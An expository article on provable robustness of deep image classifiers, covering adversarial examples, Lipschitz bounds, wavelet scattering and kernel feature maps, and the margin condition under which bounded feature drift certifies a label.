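# From stable features to robust decisions: provable robustness in deep classifiers

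## Stable features, robust decisions and certificates: the basic definitions

A deep classifier is a neural network that sorts inputs, such as photographs, into a fixed set of classes. Provable robustness is the part of machine learning that tries to show, by mathematical proof and not only by testing, that small changes to an input cannot change the class the network picks. The field developed after 2013, when researchers found that accurate image classifiers would misclassify images altered too slightly for a person to notice. Some of the resulting proofs show that the quantities a network computes before picking a class change little when the input changes little. These proofs do not by themselves show that the class stays the same, because even a small change in those quantities can switch the network's choice from one class to another.

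### The classifier in three steps

We can divide a classifier into three steps. First, the feature map Φ, or encoder, turns an input x (for an image, the list of its pixel values) into a feature vector Φ(x). The head then turns the features into one score per class, often called a logit. The head is often a single linear layer, so the score of class k is w_k · Φ(x) + b_k, where w_k is the weight vector of that class and b_k is a constant. Finally, the classifier picks the class with the highest score (the arg max).

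The division between the features and the head is partly a convention, since the output of any layer in a deep network could serve as the features. Usually the features are the input to the last linear layer. The division between the scores and the choice is not a convention, because in standard networks the features and scores are continuous functions of the input, while the choice is discontinuous.

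### Adversarial examples

The study of deliberate small changes began as a security question. In *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017; first presented in 2013) treated evasion as the optimisation problem of finding the point within a fixed distance of a malicious sample that the classifier scores as least malicious. Their classifiers assigned labels by comparing a continuous score with a threshold, so an attacker could use gradient descent to lower the score until it crossed the threshold. One target detected malicious PDF files from keyword counts. The attacker could add keywords but not remove any, and five to ten additions were almost always enough to evade a linear support vector machine, a classifier with a flat boundary between its two classes.

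Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, found the same weakness in deep image classifiers and introduced the term "adversarial example" for an input changed slightly so that the classifier gets it wrong. For an image x and a chosen wrong label, they searched for the smallest perturbation r that makes the network assign that label to x + r. Solving this exactly is hard, so they used an approximate optimiser, which still succeeded on every sample in every network they studied. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, perturbations of about 0.06 per pixel (on a brightness scale from 0 to 1) reduced accuracy to zero. Random noise of size 1 made the digits hardly readable, yet the network still got 51% of them right, because the harmful perturbations lie in particular directions that random noise rarely hits.

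They also offered a first explanation. A network is a chain of layers, and each layer can stretch the distance between two inputs by at most some factor, so the whole network can stretch it by at most the product of these factors. For AlexNet, a well-known image classifier of 2012, their bounds for the eight layers lie between 2.75 and 11, and the product is about 793,000. A bound this large allows an invisible change of pixels to grow into an enormous change of scores. It does not show that this happens, as Szegedy and colleagues pointed out, because it is only an upper bound. They also remarked that small bounds guarantee the absence of adversarial examples, but this does not follow, because very little amplification is needed to swap the two highest scores if they are nearly equal.

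Linear classifiers are also vulnerable to adversarial examples. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) made this point in reply to the many readers who took the vulnerability as a flaw of deep networks in particular. The figures of Szegedy and colleagues support it, since reducing accuracy on the training digits to zero took nearly the same average distortion for a linear classifier (0.062) as for a network with two hidden layers (0.058).

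### Measuring the change

To define "slightly" with a number, we need a norm, which is a rule for measuring the size of a perturbation. The ℓ2 norm is ordinary length, the ℓ∞ norm is the largest absolute change to any coordinate, and the ℓ1 norm is the sum of the absolute changes to all coordinates. *SoK* (Li, Xie and Li, 2020) illustrates that, in two dimensions, the inputs within a given distance of a point fill a circle under ℓ2, a square under ℓ∞ and a diamond under ℓ1. The perturbation budget ε is the largest perturbation size allowed under the stated norm.

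*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public ranking of robust models, set perturbation budgets that have become customary. For CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, the budgets are 8/255 in ℓ∞ (eight of the 255 steps of brightness) and 0.5 in ℓ2. For the larger photographs of ImageNet, the budget is 4/255 in ℓ∞. These budgets are meant to be small enough that no change within them alters what the picture shows. A robustness figure means little without its norm, because budgets in different norms can allow very different perturbations. For example, shifting all 3,072 numbers of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 stays within the ℓ∞ budget but has an ℓ2 length of about 1.7, more than three times the ℓ2 budget.

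The Lipschitz constant of a function f is the largest factor by which it can stretch the distance between two inputs. Put formally, it is the smallest L for which

‖f(x) − f(x′)‖ ≤ L ‖x − x′‖ for all x and x′.

Szegedy and colleagues relied on the rule that the Lipschitz constant of a composition is at most the product of the Lipschitz constants of its parts. Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026) give the short proof in *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*. The composition's constant can be much smaller than the product, because consecutive layers need not stretch the same direction most.

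For the feature map the quantity of interest is the feature drift, the largest distance the features of a given input can move within the budget:

drift(x, ε) = the maximum of ‖Φ(x + δ) − Φ(x)‖ over all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.

If Φ has Lipschitz constant L, the drift is at most Lε at every input. Theorems on the stability of features to small perturbations give bounds of this kind.

For the scores, the quantity is the margin, the top score minus the runner-up. *Stable neural networks and connections to continuous dynamical systems* (2025) describes it as "some wiggle room" in the prediction. The literature also uses "margin" for a different quantity, the distance from an input to the nearest input with another label. The margin between scores depends on an arbitrary scale. Multiplying all scores by 1,000 leaves every label unchanged but makes both the margin and the Lipschitz constant of the scores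 1,000 times larger. In *The Price of Robustness*, von Berg, Fono and colleagues (2026) conclude that the Lipschitz constant of the score function is uninformative on its own. The same is true of the margin, but their ratio is informative about the decision.

### Why no classifier is stable everywhere

A classifier f is ε-robust at an input x if f(x′) = f(x) for every x′ within distance ε of x. Only a classifier that gives every input the same label is ε-robust at every input.

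Suppose the possible inputs form a connected set, such as all images with brightness values between 0 and 1, and a classifier labels one photograph "cat" and another "dog". If we gradually blend the first into the second, the features and scores change continuously, but the label must switch abruptly somewhere along the way. Near that switch, there are two images, arbitrarily close together, with different labels. The classifier therefore cannot be ε-robust everywhere for any ε > 0, because we could then go from the cat to the dog in steps shorter than ε without the label changing.

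Zhou, Shaikh and colleagues (2022), in *A Domain-Theoretic Framework for Robustness Analysis of Neural Networks*, prove the general result that a continuous classifier on a connected input space is constant. If a classifier is continuous, the inputs with any one label form an open set, meaning that all sufficiently close inputs share that label. Two or more labels would then split the connected space into disjoint open pieces, which is impossible. Their framework allows a robust approximation to a non-constant classifier, but the approximation must return more than one label at some inputs.

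Since every function with a finite Lipschitz constant is continuous, no useful classifier has one. (When papers speak of a Lipschitz classifier, they mean that its scores have a known constant.) Liu and Hansen (2025), in *Do stable neural networks exist for classification problems?*, take this as a sign that the Lipschitz constant is the wrong yardstick for labels. They compare a function that jumps once, at zero, with one that takes one value on the rational numbers and another on the irrationals. Both have an infinite constant. Yet every input of the first function except zero keeps some distance from the jump, and every input of the second has a differently labelled neighbour arbitrarily close by. What tells them apart is the distance to the decision boundary,

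h(x) = the infimum of ‖x − z‖ over all z with f(z) ≠ f(x),

and this is the quantity that a guarantee has to be about. It is a property of one input at a time. Some inputs will always lie next to the boundary, and the most one can ask is that the inputs that matter do not.

A certificate is a radius, computed for one input x, within which the label provably does not change. It is a lower bound on h(x), and the largest possible certificate is h(x) itself.

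### A linear classifier with numbers

Suppose inputs have two coordinates, x₁ and x₂, and the features are the coordinates themselves. These features are very stable, since a perturbation of length ε moves them by exactly ε. If class A has the score 3x₁ + 4x₂ and class B has the constant score 10, the decision boundary is the line 3x₁ + 4x₂ = 10. An input's ℓ2 distance from this line is its margin divided by 5, the length of the vector (3, 4).

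| | P = (3, 4) | Q = (2, 1.1) |
|---|---|---|
| Score of A | 25 | 10.4 |
| Score of B | 10 | 10 |
| Margin | 15 | 0.4 |
| ℓ2 distance to the boundary | 3 | 0.08 |
| Robust at ε = 0.1 | yes | no |

Both inputs get the label A. With a budget of 0.1, an attacker can move Q to (1.94, 1.02), where A scores 9.9 and B scores higher. The same budget lowers P's margin by at most 0.5, leaving it at 14.5 or above. The feature drift is 0.1 in both cases and the head is the same, so we cannot distinguish the safe input from the fragile one by drift alone. The inputs differ in their normalised margin, which is the score difference divided by the norm of the difference between the two classes' weight vectors. When there are several rival classes, the normalised margin is the smallest of these quotients. For a linear head, it equals the distance in feature space to the nearest decision boundary.

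The distance also depends on the norm. In ℓ∞, P is only 15/7, or about 2.1, from the boundary, because the attacker may change both coordinates by the full budget at once. In ℓ1 the distance is 15/4, or 3.75.

### Robust, provably robust and correct

Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, stress that robustness and certifiability are logically independent. The linear classifier is fully certifiable, because a one-line formula gives the exact distance to the decision boundary for every input. The formula gives 0.08 for Q, which is a valid certificate for a prediction that is not robust at 0.1. The reverse case, a model that is hard to fool but cannot be proved robust, is common among deep networks.

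To compare networks, researchers need a measure that covers a whole test set. The true robust accuracy at ε is the share of test inputs that the classifier labels correctly and at which it is ε-robust. Computing it exactly is infeasible for most networks, so researchers bound it from above and below. Empirical robust accuracy, the share of test inputs still classified correctly under the attacks tried, is an upper bound because a better attack may find more failures. Certified accuracy, the share classified correctly and certified at ε, is a lower bound because an input without a certificate may still be robust.

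Either bound can be far from the true value. In the PDF experiments of Biggio and colleagues, neural networks at first seemed much more robust than support vector machines because the networks' scores were almost flat far from the boundary, so the attack had no slope to follow and stopped after a few steps. Once the attack also steered towards typical legitimate files, it succeeded much more often. Li and colleagues note that when a proof method fails on an input, either the input is not robust or the method is too loose to show that it is.

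Mao, Balauca and Vechev (2024) measured both bounds on the same networks in *CTBENCH*, and the gap between them can be wide. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255 in ℓ∞, a network trained on adversarial examples classified 88.67% of test images correctly when clean and 72.41% under attack. Its certified accuracy was about zero, because the verifier failed to certify any of the first ten images with 1,000 seconds for each. Its true robust accuracy could therefore lie almost anywhere below 72.41%. A second network, trained to make proofs easier, reached 78.82% on clean images, 67.69% under attack and 64.41% certified. Its true robust accuracy is known to within about three points, but its clean accuracy is nearly ten points lower than the first network's.

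A certificate does not show that the label is correct. If P really belongs to class B, its certificate of radius 3 is still valid but protects a wrong label. In *Position*, Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) argue against describing a certificate as the distance to the nearest adversarial example. It bounds the distance to the nearest input that the classifier labels differently, and the certified input may itself be adversarial. A classifier that always answers "cat" has an unlimited certificate everywhere. For this reason, certified accuracy counts only inputs with the right label. On CIFAR-10, which has ten equally frequent classes, this classifier's certified accuracy would be 10% at every budget. No certificate can check the label of a new input, because the true label is not available when the classifier runs.

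The first question is when a proven bound on feature drift also guarantees that the label stays the same. P and Q show that this requires some knowledge of where the features lie relative to the head's boundary. The second question is whether we can guarantee the whole decision, from input to label, for a large share of ordinary inputs with a classifier accurate enough to be useful.

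## Feature maps with proven stability: wavelet scattering and convolutional kernels

Much of the theory of stable features grew out of the scattering transform, a feature map that Mallat (2011) built from wavelets, which are short, localised waves, in *Group Invariant Scattering*. It is structured like a convolutional network, which slides small filters across an image, but its filters come from a formula instead of training. Mallat proved bounds on how much its features change when the input is deformed or has noise added to it.

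### Noise and deformation

Noise adds a perturbation δ to the pixel values, and the budgets ε defined so far limit changes of this kind. A deformation moves the values to new positions. If x(u) is the brightness at position u, the deformed image is

x_τ(u) = x(u − τ(u)),

where τ(u) is the displacement at u. Two numbers describe its size. The largest displacement is ‖τ‖∞, and ‖∇τ‖∞ is the largest rate at which the displacement varies from place to place, which measures local stretching. A plain shift has no stretching at all. Enlarging a picture by 1% stretches it by about 0.01 everywhere, even if points near its edge travel many pixels.

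A small deformation of an image can be a large perturbation in the ℓ2 norm. Suppose a 32 × 32 greyscale image has alternating black and white columns, each one pixel wide. Shifting it by one pixel swaps black and white everywhere, a perturbation of ℓ2 length 32, or 64 times the customary budget of 0.5. Most noise, in turn, is not a deformation. For example, noise changes a uniformly grey image, but moving its pixels around does not. A bound for one kind of change therefore does not give a useful bound for the other.

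Deformations matter because they account for much of the variation within a class, such as the differences between people's handwriting. It might seem best to make the features ignore them completely. Bruna and Mallat (2012), in *Invariant Scattering Convolution Networks*, explain why this would go too far: a one can be deformed into a seven. Fichera, Ivkovic and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Scattering*, illustrate the same problem with a chain of deformations, each of them small, which together change what the image shows. The aim is therefore that the features change in proportion to the deformation:

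‖Φ(x_τ) − Φ(x)‖ ≤ C ‖x‖ ‖∇τ‖∞ for some constant C.

This condition makes the features invariant to shifts, since a shift has ∇τ = 0.

### Why the Fourier modulus fails

The Fourier transform offers an easy way to ignore shifts. It writes a signal as a sum of waves, and shifting the signal changes only their phases, so the amplitudes, called the Fourier modulus, are the same for every shifted copy. The Fourier modulus is also stable to noise, because the Fourier transform preserves ℓ2 distances up to a fixed factor and discarding the phases cannot increase them.

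The Fourier modulus is not stable to deformation. Mallat considers a wave of frequency ξ under a smooth envelope, so that the Fourier modulus has a single peak at ξ. Stretching the signal by a small fraction s moves the peak to (1 − s)ξ and changes the modulus by roughly s|ξ|‖x‖. This change grows with the frequency, so no single constant C can bound it by Cs‖x‖ for all signals. For example, a 1% stretch moves a peak at 100 to 99 and a peak at 10,000 to 9,900. If both peaks are about 10 wide, the low-frequency peak still overlaps its old position almost entirely, but the high-frequency peak does not overlap its old position at all, and the stretched signal's features are as far from the original features as those of an unrelated signal.

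The remedy is to measure strength in frequency bands that widen as the frequency rises. A band from 8,000 to 16,000 contains the peak before and after the stretch. Wavelets provide such bands because each is a scaled copy of one short wave, and compressing a wave in space widens its range of frequencies.

### The scattering transform step by step

The transform repeats three operations.

1. Filter the image with wavelets ψ_λ of several scales and orientations λ. Each output, x ⋆ ψ_λ, records where the image has detail of that scale and orientation.
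2. Take the modulus |x ⋆ ψ_λ| at every position, which replaces the oscillating output with its envelope.
3. Average the envelope over a window of width 2^J. The average hardly changes when the image shifts by much less than 2^J.

The modulus is necessary because a wavelet's values sum to zero, so averaging its raw output over the whole image would always give zero. Bruna and Mallat report that any operation used in its place must act on each position separately if deforming its input is to give the same result as deforming its output. If the operation must also preserve length and never increase distances, the modulus is the only choice, up to a constant phase.

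Averaging discards the finer variation of the envelope. To recover it, we filter the envelope |x ⋆ ψ_λ| with wavelets again, take the modulus and average. A feature of the second layer is then

| |x ⋆ ψ_λ₁| ⋆ ψ_λ₂ | ⋆ φ_J,

where φ_J is the averaging window. Further layers work in the same way. The full feature vector collects the averages from all layers, together with a plain average of the image.

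A few layers are enough in practice. For photographs from the Caltech-101 collection, Bruna and Mallat found that the plain average and the first three layers together held about 99% of the features' squared length. The second layer adds information that the first lacks. They show two textures with the same Fourier magnitudes and nearly the same first-layer features, but clearly different second-layer features. With a simple classifier, scattering features gave the best results of their time on handwritten digits.

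### What Mallat proved

For noise, the theorem is that scattering never increases an ℓ2 distance:

‖S(x) − S(y)‖ ≤ ‖x − y‖ for all x and y.

The proof relies on Mallat's choice of wavelets and averaging window, which together cover all frequencies evenly, so filtering preserves length. The modulus cannot increase distances, since ||a| − |b|| ≤ |a − b|. Each layer outputs its averages and passes its envelopes to the next layer. The squared distance entering a layer is therefore at least the squared distance between its outputs plus the squared distance it passes on. When we add these inequalities over all layers, the intermediate terms cancel, so the total squared distance between the outputs is at most ‖x − y‖².

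Scattering thus has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1 at any depth, compared with a bound of about 793,000 for AlexNet, and its feature drift is at most ε at every input. Raw pixels also have a Lipschitz constant of 1, so this theorem alone gives no reason to prefer scattering features to pixels. The theorem is useful because it shows that scattering's stability to deformation does not come with greater sensitivity to noise.

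The deformation theorem, in the simplified form that Bruna and Mallat give for images of limited extent, is

‖S(x_τ) − S(x)‖ ≤ C m ‖x‖ (2^(−J) ‖τ‖∞ + ‖∇τ‖∞),

where m is the number of layers. It omits a term for the second derivative of τ, which is negligible when the deformation is smooth. The first term in the brackets comes from displacement and shrinks as the averaging window grows. With a wide enough window only the stretching matters, as the condition above requires. Mallat assumes that the stretching is at most 1/2, which keeps the deformation from folding the image over itself.

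Mallat's proof splits the change in the features into two parts. The first comes from moving the averaged outputs, and a wide averaging window makes it small. The second is the difference between deforming an image before filtering and deforming it afterwards. For wavelets this difference is small when the stretching is small, because each wavelet covers only a small region, within which a smooth deformation is nearly a shift. The bound has the right order of magnitude, since a uniform stretch by a small fraction s moves the features by at least s‖x‖/2. However, Mallat proves only that some constant C exists and gives no value for it, so we can compute the drift under noise but not under a given deformation.

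Stability depends on the smoothness of the deformation. Mallat required the deformation to have two derivatives. Nicola and Trapasso (2022), in *Stability of the Scattering Transform for Deformations with Minimal Regularity*, lowered this to slightly more than one. They also showed that a small displacement alone does not guarantee stability. Their counterexample squeezes a signal and its deformation together to ever finer scales. The displacement shrinks towards zero, but the stretching stays the same and the features still change by at least a fixed amount. They left open whether bounding the stretching is enough without further smoothness.

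An attacker who can move each pixel independently can make the deformation irregular. For arbitrary displacements τ, Nicola and Trapasso (2021), in *On the Stability of Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, proved a bound for every feature map with a finite Lipschitz constant. The features change by at most a constant times ‖τ‖∞/s, where ‖τ‖∞ is the largest displacement and s is the scale of the finest detail in the signal, as long as this ratio is below 1. They also showed that scattering networks, despite their carefully chosen wavelets, do no better in general against irregular deformations.

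### Other filters

Trained networks do not use Mallat's wavelets, but Wiatowski and Bölcskei (2015) extended his theory to a wide range of filters and non-linearities in *A Mathematical Theory of Deep Convolutional Neural Networks for Feature Extraction*. The filters can be other designed waveforms, random filters, or filters learned from data, as listed in *Deep Convolutional Neural Networks on Cartoon Functions* (2016). The feature map is still non-expansive, provided that the filters meet a condition on their total strength. The proof again sums over the layers so that the intermediate terms cancel.

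Their deformation bound works differently from Mallat's. They call the method decoupling, because it treats the network and the signal separately. The network does not increase distances, so

‖Φ(x_τ) − Φ(x)‖ ≤ ‖x_τ − x‖,

and it remains to show that the image itself changes little. This is true of signals without very high frequencies, and the bound grows in proportion to the highest frequency present. *Deep Convolutional Neural Networks on Cartoon Functions* proves a similar result for a model of images as smooth regions with sharp edges.

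The more general bound is weaker. For the striped image, its right-hand side is 32, so it allows the large change that Mallat's construction was meant to prevent. Bietti and Mairal (2017), in *Group Invariance, Stability to Deformations, and Complexity of Deep Convolutional Representations*, object that such a result only shows that the features are no more sensitive to deformations than the original signal. Wiatowski and Bölcskei also distinguish the two results, calling theirs a "sensitivity" bound and Mallat's a "stability" bound.

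The condition on filter strength is also restrictive, since ordinary training does not enforce it. Without it, the Lipschitz constant has to be computed for each network. *Lipschitz Properties for Deep Convolutional Networks* (Balan, Singh and Zou, 2017) found that a naive calculation can give a much larger bound than a more careful one. *On Lipschitz Bounds of General Convolutional Neural Networks* (Zou, Balan and Singh, 2018) turned the careful calculation into a linear program. For each layer, the program limits how much squared distance can leave as features and how much can pass to the next layer, then finds the largest total squared distance across the features that these limits allow. For scattering networks, it gives the optimal value of 1.

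Zou and colleagues compared three estimates of the factor by which the convolutional parts of two trained image classifiers, AlexNet and GoogleNet, multiply squared distances. The proven bound was about a thousand times larger than the largest local factor they could find numerically, which was about 1. Between ImageNet images, the factor was only about 0.001. This last figure does not show that the networks resist attacks, because differences between natural images, like random noise, rarely point in the directions an attacker would choose.

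### Convolutional kernels

Bietti and Mairal's feature map resembles an ordinary convolutional network more closely than scattering does, but it still has a deformation bound, which depends on the architecture. Each layer collects the small patch of values around every position, maps each patch to a vector, and averages neighbouring vectors with a Gaussian window.

The middle step maps patches to vectors using a kernel, a function that measures the similarity of two patches z and z′ and equals the inner product of their vectors. These vectors may have infinitely many coordinates, but we don't need to write them down because we can compute their lengths and the distances between them from the kernel. Bietti and Mairal use kernels of the form ‖z‖‖z′‖κ(c), where c is the cosine of the angle between the patches and κ(c) is, for instance, e^(c−1). They prove that this mapping preserves the length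 of every patch and never increases the distance between two patches. Collecting patches and averaging don't increase distances either, so the whole feature map is non-expansive.

For n layers, their deformation bound is

‖Φ(x_τ) − Φ(x)‖ ≤ (C₁(1 + n) ‖∇τ‖∞ + (C₂/σ_n) ‖τ‖∞) ‖x‖,

where σ_n is the width of the last averaging window. In words, the features move in proportion to the stretching, with a factor that grows with depth, plus a displacement term that a wide final window makes small. As in Mallat's theorem, the stretching must not exceed 1/2. The theorem also assumes some initial blurring of the image, such as a camera produces.

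The constant C₁ depends on the patch size relative to the previous layer's averaging window, and for images it grows roughly as the cube of this ratio. Several layers with small patches therefore give a better bound than a few layers with large ones, even though the factor 1 + n increases with depth. Bietti and Mairal point out that this matches the preference for 3 × 3 filters in modern networks.

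A convolutional kernel network, the practical version of the construction, projects the infinitely long vectors onto a finite set of directions learned from data. The projection loses some information but cannot increase distances, so the stability bound still holds under this limited kind of learning. For ordinary networks with freely trained filters, Bietti and Mairal prove a similar bound on the predictions, but it is multiplied by the product of the layers' stretching factors. This product can be enormous, as with AlexNet, so the bound covers learned filters but may not be small.

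### Deformation stability in trained networks

A trained network may be stable even if the theorems do not prove it. Ruderman, Rabinowitz and colleagues (2018), in *Pooling is neither necessary nor sufficient for appropriate deformation stability in CNNs*, tested this on ImageNet and CIFAR-10. They laid a grid of control points over each image, moved every point at random by up to 10 pixels for ImageNet or 2 for CIFAR-10, and interpolated smoothly between the points. They then measured how much each layer's features changed, relative to the typical distance between the features of two unrelated images.

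They mainly studied pooling layers, which summarise neighbouring values much as Mallat's averaging does. Before training, networks with pooling were less sensitive to deformation than networks without it. Training made the pooled networks more sensitive, and both kinds ended with nearly the same pattern of sensitivity across layers. Training seems to adjust stability largely through the smoothness of the filters. Randomly initialised networks with smoother filters were more stable, and networks trained on artificial tasks with stronger deformations learned smoother filters.

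These experiments undermine the idea that more stability is always better. *Relative stability toward diffeomorphisms indicates performance in deep nets* (Petrini, Favero and colleagues, 2021) confirmed that stability to diffeomorphisms, which are smooth, invertible deformations, does not by itself correlate strongly with accuracy on standard image datasets. Test error does correlate strongly with a ratio R, the sensitivity to deformations divided by the sensitivity to generic changes. R starts near 1 in an untrained network and falls by several orders of magnitude during training in the best architectures. Across 15 architectures on CIFAR-10, the test error was about 0.2√R, so a ratio of 0.01 corresponds to an error of about 2%.

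This result does not establish robustness, because a network can also lower R by becoming more sensitive to generic changes, including noise, which raises the ratio's denominator. Architecture also matters. In the doctoral thesis *Breaking the Curse of Dimensionality in Deep Neural Networks* (Petrini, 2023), convolutional networks learned to ignore deformations during training, while fully connected networks, in which every unit receives every input, became worse at ignoring them.

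Both sets of measurements use random deformations, so they capture typical behaviour. Ruderman and colleagues note that earlier studies searched for the worst geometric transformation and found that convolutional networks can be quite sensitive to it. A network can be stable to nearly all small deformations and still fail under a few.

### Labels, classes and the head

None of the theorems in this section involves labels, so they apply equally to a clear digit and to a figure halfway between a one and a seven.

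These stability bounds also do not guarantee that the classes stay apart. Non-expansiveness only limits distances from above, so if two images of different classes are 5 apart, their features are at most 5 apart and may be much closer. A feature map that sends every image to zero satisfies every stability bound given here. Mallat rules out this extreme case by proving that scattering, with suitable wavelets, preserves the norm of every signal, but two vectors with the same norm can still be close together or identical. Bietti and Mairal prove that one can reconstruct the image from their full, infinite-dimensional features, but they add that the reconstruction may be unstable, in which case quite different images can have nearly the same features.

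Whether the classes lie far apart therefore depends on the data. Bietti and Mairal measured distances between images of handwritten digits in a two-layer version of their feature map. On average, slightly deformed copies of an image were closest to it, other images of the same digit were further away, and images of different digits were furthest. This is encouraging, but the results are averages over sets of 20 images, not worst-case distances.

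Scattering also leaves the head entirely to the user. For example, Fichera and colleagues combine scattering features with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts a value together with its uncertainty, and fit it separately to each task. A head can magnify small changes in the features, and in Bietti and Mairal's framework the norm of the prediction function limits this magnification. Knowing the head's size is still not enough to tell whether an input is robust, because the earlier inputs P and Q shared a non-expansive feature map and a head, but only P was robust.

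## The condition under which stable features give a robust decision

A bound on feature drift guarantees that the label won't change if the features start further from the head's decision boundary than the budget allows them to move. The proof for a linear head takes a few lines and shows what we need to know besides the stability of the features.

### The proof for a linear head

Suppose the classifier assigns the input x to class y. Writing s_k for the score of class k, the lead of y over a rival class j is

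s_y(x) − s_j(x) = (w_y − w_j) · Φ(x) + b_y − b_j.

An attacker changes the input to x + δ, with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε. The constants b_y and b_j stay the same, so the new lead is

s_y(x + δ) − s_j(x + δ) = s_y(x) − s_j(x) + (w_y − w_j) · (Φ(x + δ) − Φ(x)).

The last term is an inner product of two vectors. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, its size is at most the product of their lengths, and the length of the second vector is at most drift(x, ε). The new lead is therefore at least

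s_y(x) − s_j(x) − ‖w_y − w_j‖ · drift(x, ε).

If this is positive for every rival j, class y still has the highest score. Dividing by ‖w_y − w_j‖ gives the margin condition: the label cannot change anywhere within the budget if

drift(x, ε) < the minimum over j ≠ y of (s_y(x) − s_j(x)) / ‖w_y − w_j‖.

The right-hand side is the normalised margin. No weaker condition on the drift alone would guarantee the decision, because moving the features this distance straight towards the nearest boundary produces a tie. The proof uses the ℓ2 norm for the features, but the input budget can be in any norm. If we measure the features in ℓ∞ instead, we divide by the ℓ1 norm of the weight difference.

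When Φ has Lipschitz constant L, a perturbation of size ε moves the features by at most Lε, so the normalised margin divided by L is a certificate. Scattering has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1, so the normalised margin of a linear head on scattering features is itself an ℓ2 certificate. The proof also covers deformations, because it does not depend on what moves the features, but we cannot compute a certificate for them because Mallat's constant C is unknown. The theorems on sparse-coding networks use the same kind of argument to get from features to labels.

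### An example with three classes

Suppose the feature map has a Lipschitz constant of 1 and an input has the features (1, 1). The head has three classes.

| Class | Weight vector | Constant | Score | A's lead | Length of weight difference from A | Distance to boundary with A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (3, 4) | 0 | 7 | – | – | – |
| B | (−3, −4) | 12 | 5 | 2 | 10 | 0.2 |
| C | (3, 3) | 0 | 6 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

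The classifier picks A. The runner-up is C, but the boundary with B is only a fifth as far away as the boundary with C, because the weight vectors of A and B point in opposite directions, so any movement that lowers A's score raises B's. The normalised margin is 0.2.

With a budget of 0.1, A's lead over B falls by at most 10 × 0.1 = 1 and its lead over C by at most 0.1, so A still wins. With a budget of 0.3 we have no guarantee. If the attacker can move the features to (0.88, 0.84), which is 0.2 away, A and B tie at 6, and moving them any further in that direction makes B win.

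The plain margin of 1 would have identified the wrong rival as the nearest. Ngnawé, Sahoo and colleagues (2024) note in *Detecting Brittle Decisions for Free* that the plain margin is enough when all the weight vectors are equally far apart, because dividing every margin by the same distance does not change which rival is nearest.

Some papers use a simpler but cruder condition. A cosine head, common with image-text encoders, takes the inner product of a unit feature vector and a unit class vector. Since two unit class vectors are at most 2 apart, the label cannot change if the feature drift is below half the margin, as *Closed-Loop Bidirectional Prompting for Adversarial Robustness of Vision Language Models* (2026) proves. Using the actual distances between class vectors allows more drift. For example, if every two class vectors have a cosine of 0.8, they are about 0.63 apart, and the features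 can safely move more than three times as far.

### The three premises

A theorem on stable features supplies only the first of the premises that the margin condition needs:

1. We have an upper bound on the drift that covers every perturbation within the budget.
2. We know the head, or at least the lengths of the differences between its weight vectors.
3. At the input in question, the normalised margin is larger than the bound on the drift.

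An attack on the features cannot prove the bound on their drift, because a better attack may move them further. Measurements under random perturbations are even weaker evidence. We usually know the head, since its weights are stored with the network, so we can compute the normalised margin of any input in a single forward pass, without the true label.

Without a bound on the drift, the margin may still help rank inputs by fragility. Ngnawé and colleagues tested this on adversarially trained classifiers for CIFAR-10 and for CIFAR-100, a similar set of photographs in 100 classes. They estimated each test image's distance to the decision boundary with an attack that searches for the smallest successful perturbation. In all but two models, this distance had a strong rank correlation with the margin, up to 0.86.

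This ranking does not follow from stability. A finite Lipschitz constant means that an input's margin is at most a fixed multiple of its distance to the boundary, so an input very near the boundary must have a small margin. But an input far from the boundary can have an even smaller margin.

### The rescaling argument

We can make any feature map more stable by changing its scale. If we divide every feature by 100 and multiply every weight in the head by 100, the features become a hundred times more stable, but every input keeps the same scores and therefore the same label.

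In the three-class example, a perturbation within the budget of 0.1 now moves the features by at most 0.001 instead of 0.1. The weight differences are a hundred times longer, so the normalised margin shrinks from 0.2 to 0.002. This margin is still twice the bound on the drift, so the input is exactly as robust as before.

*Pay attention to your loss* (Béthune, Boissin and colleagues, 2021) applies this to whole networks. Dividing a network's scores by its Lipschitz constant reduces the constant to 1 without changing any label. *LiST* (2026) relates this division to temperature scaling, a standard way to adjust a classifier's confidence estimates after training.

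Béthune and colleagues trained a network with a Lipschitz constant of 1 to 99.96% accuracy on CIFAR-100 images with random labels, countering the belief that such networks cannot form complicated decision boundaries. A network that has memorised meaningless labels can therefore satisfy the same stability bound as a robust classifier.

We can therefore tell whether a stability bound guarantees a robust decision only by comparing it with the separation between classes, measured on the same scale. *Margin and Consistency Supervision for Calibrated and Robust Vision Models* (2026) states its guarantee in this form, as a ratio of the margin to the local Lipschitz constant, which is the largest factor by which the model stretches distances near the input.

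### The condition measured on trained networks

*On Transfer of Adversarial Robustness from Pretraining to Downstream Tasks* (Nern, Georgi and colleagues, 2022) estimates both sides of the margin condition on trained networks. It studies linear probing, which freezes an encoder trained on one dataset and trains only a new linear head for another task.

They proved two theorems. One is the margin condition, and the other concerns the loss, a number that measures how badly the scores fit the true label. On any fixed set of inputs, attacks within the budget raise the average loss by at most

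C × (size of the head) × (average drift),

where C is the Lipschitz constant of the loss. For cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, C is 2 and the size of the head is the length of its longest weight vector. For a bounded loss, a similar bound holds with high probability for new inputs from the same source, with an extra term that shrinks as the number of measured inputs grows. The loss theorem applies to many tasks, including regression, but it concerns an average and so guarantees no individual label.

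For the experiments, Nern and colleagues took two encoders from RobustBench, adversarially trained on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet respectively. They trained linear heads for CIFAR-10, Fashion-MNIST (small greyscale images of clothing) and Intel Image (photographs of six kinds of scenery). To estimate the drift, they attacked the features directly, using 20 gradient steps to push them as far as possible from their original values. The ℓ∞ budget was 8/255 for the CIFAR-100 encoder and 1/255 for the ImageNet encoder.

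| Encoder | New task | Average drift | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Images meeting the condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 0.98 | 70.9% | 42.2% | 13.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | Fashion-MNIST | 2.11 | 84% | 56.2% | 10.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | Intel Image | 1.05 | 78.5% | 56.8% | 26.3% |
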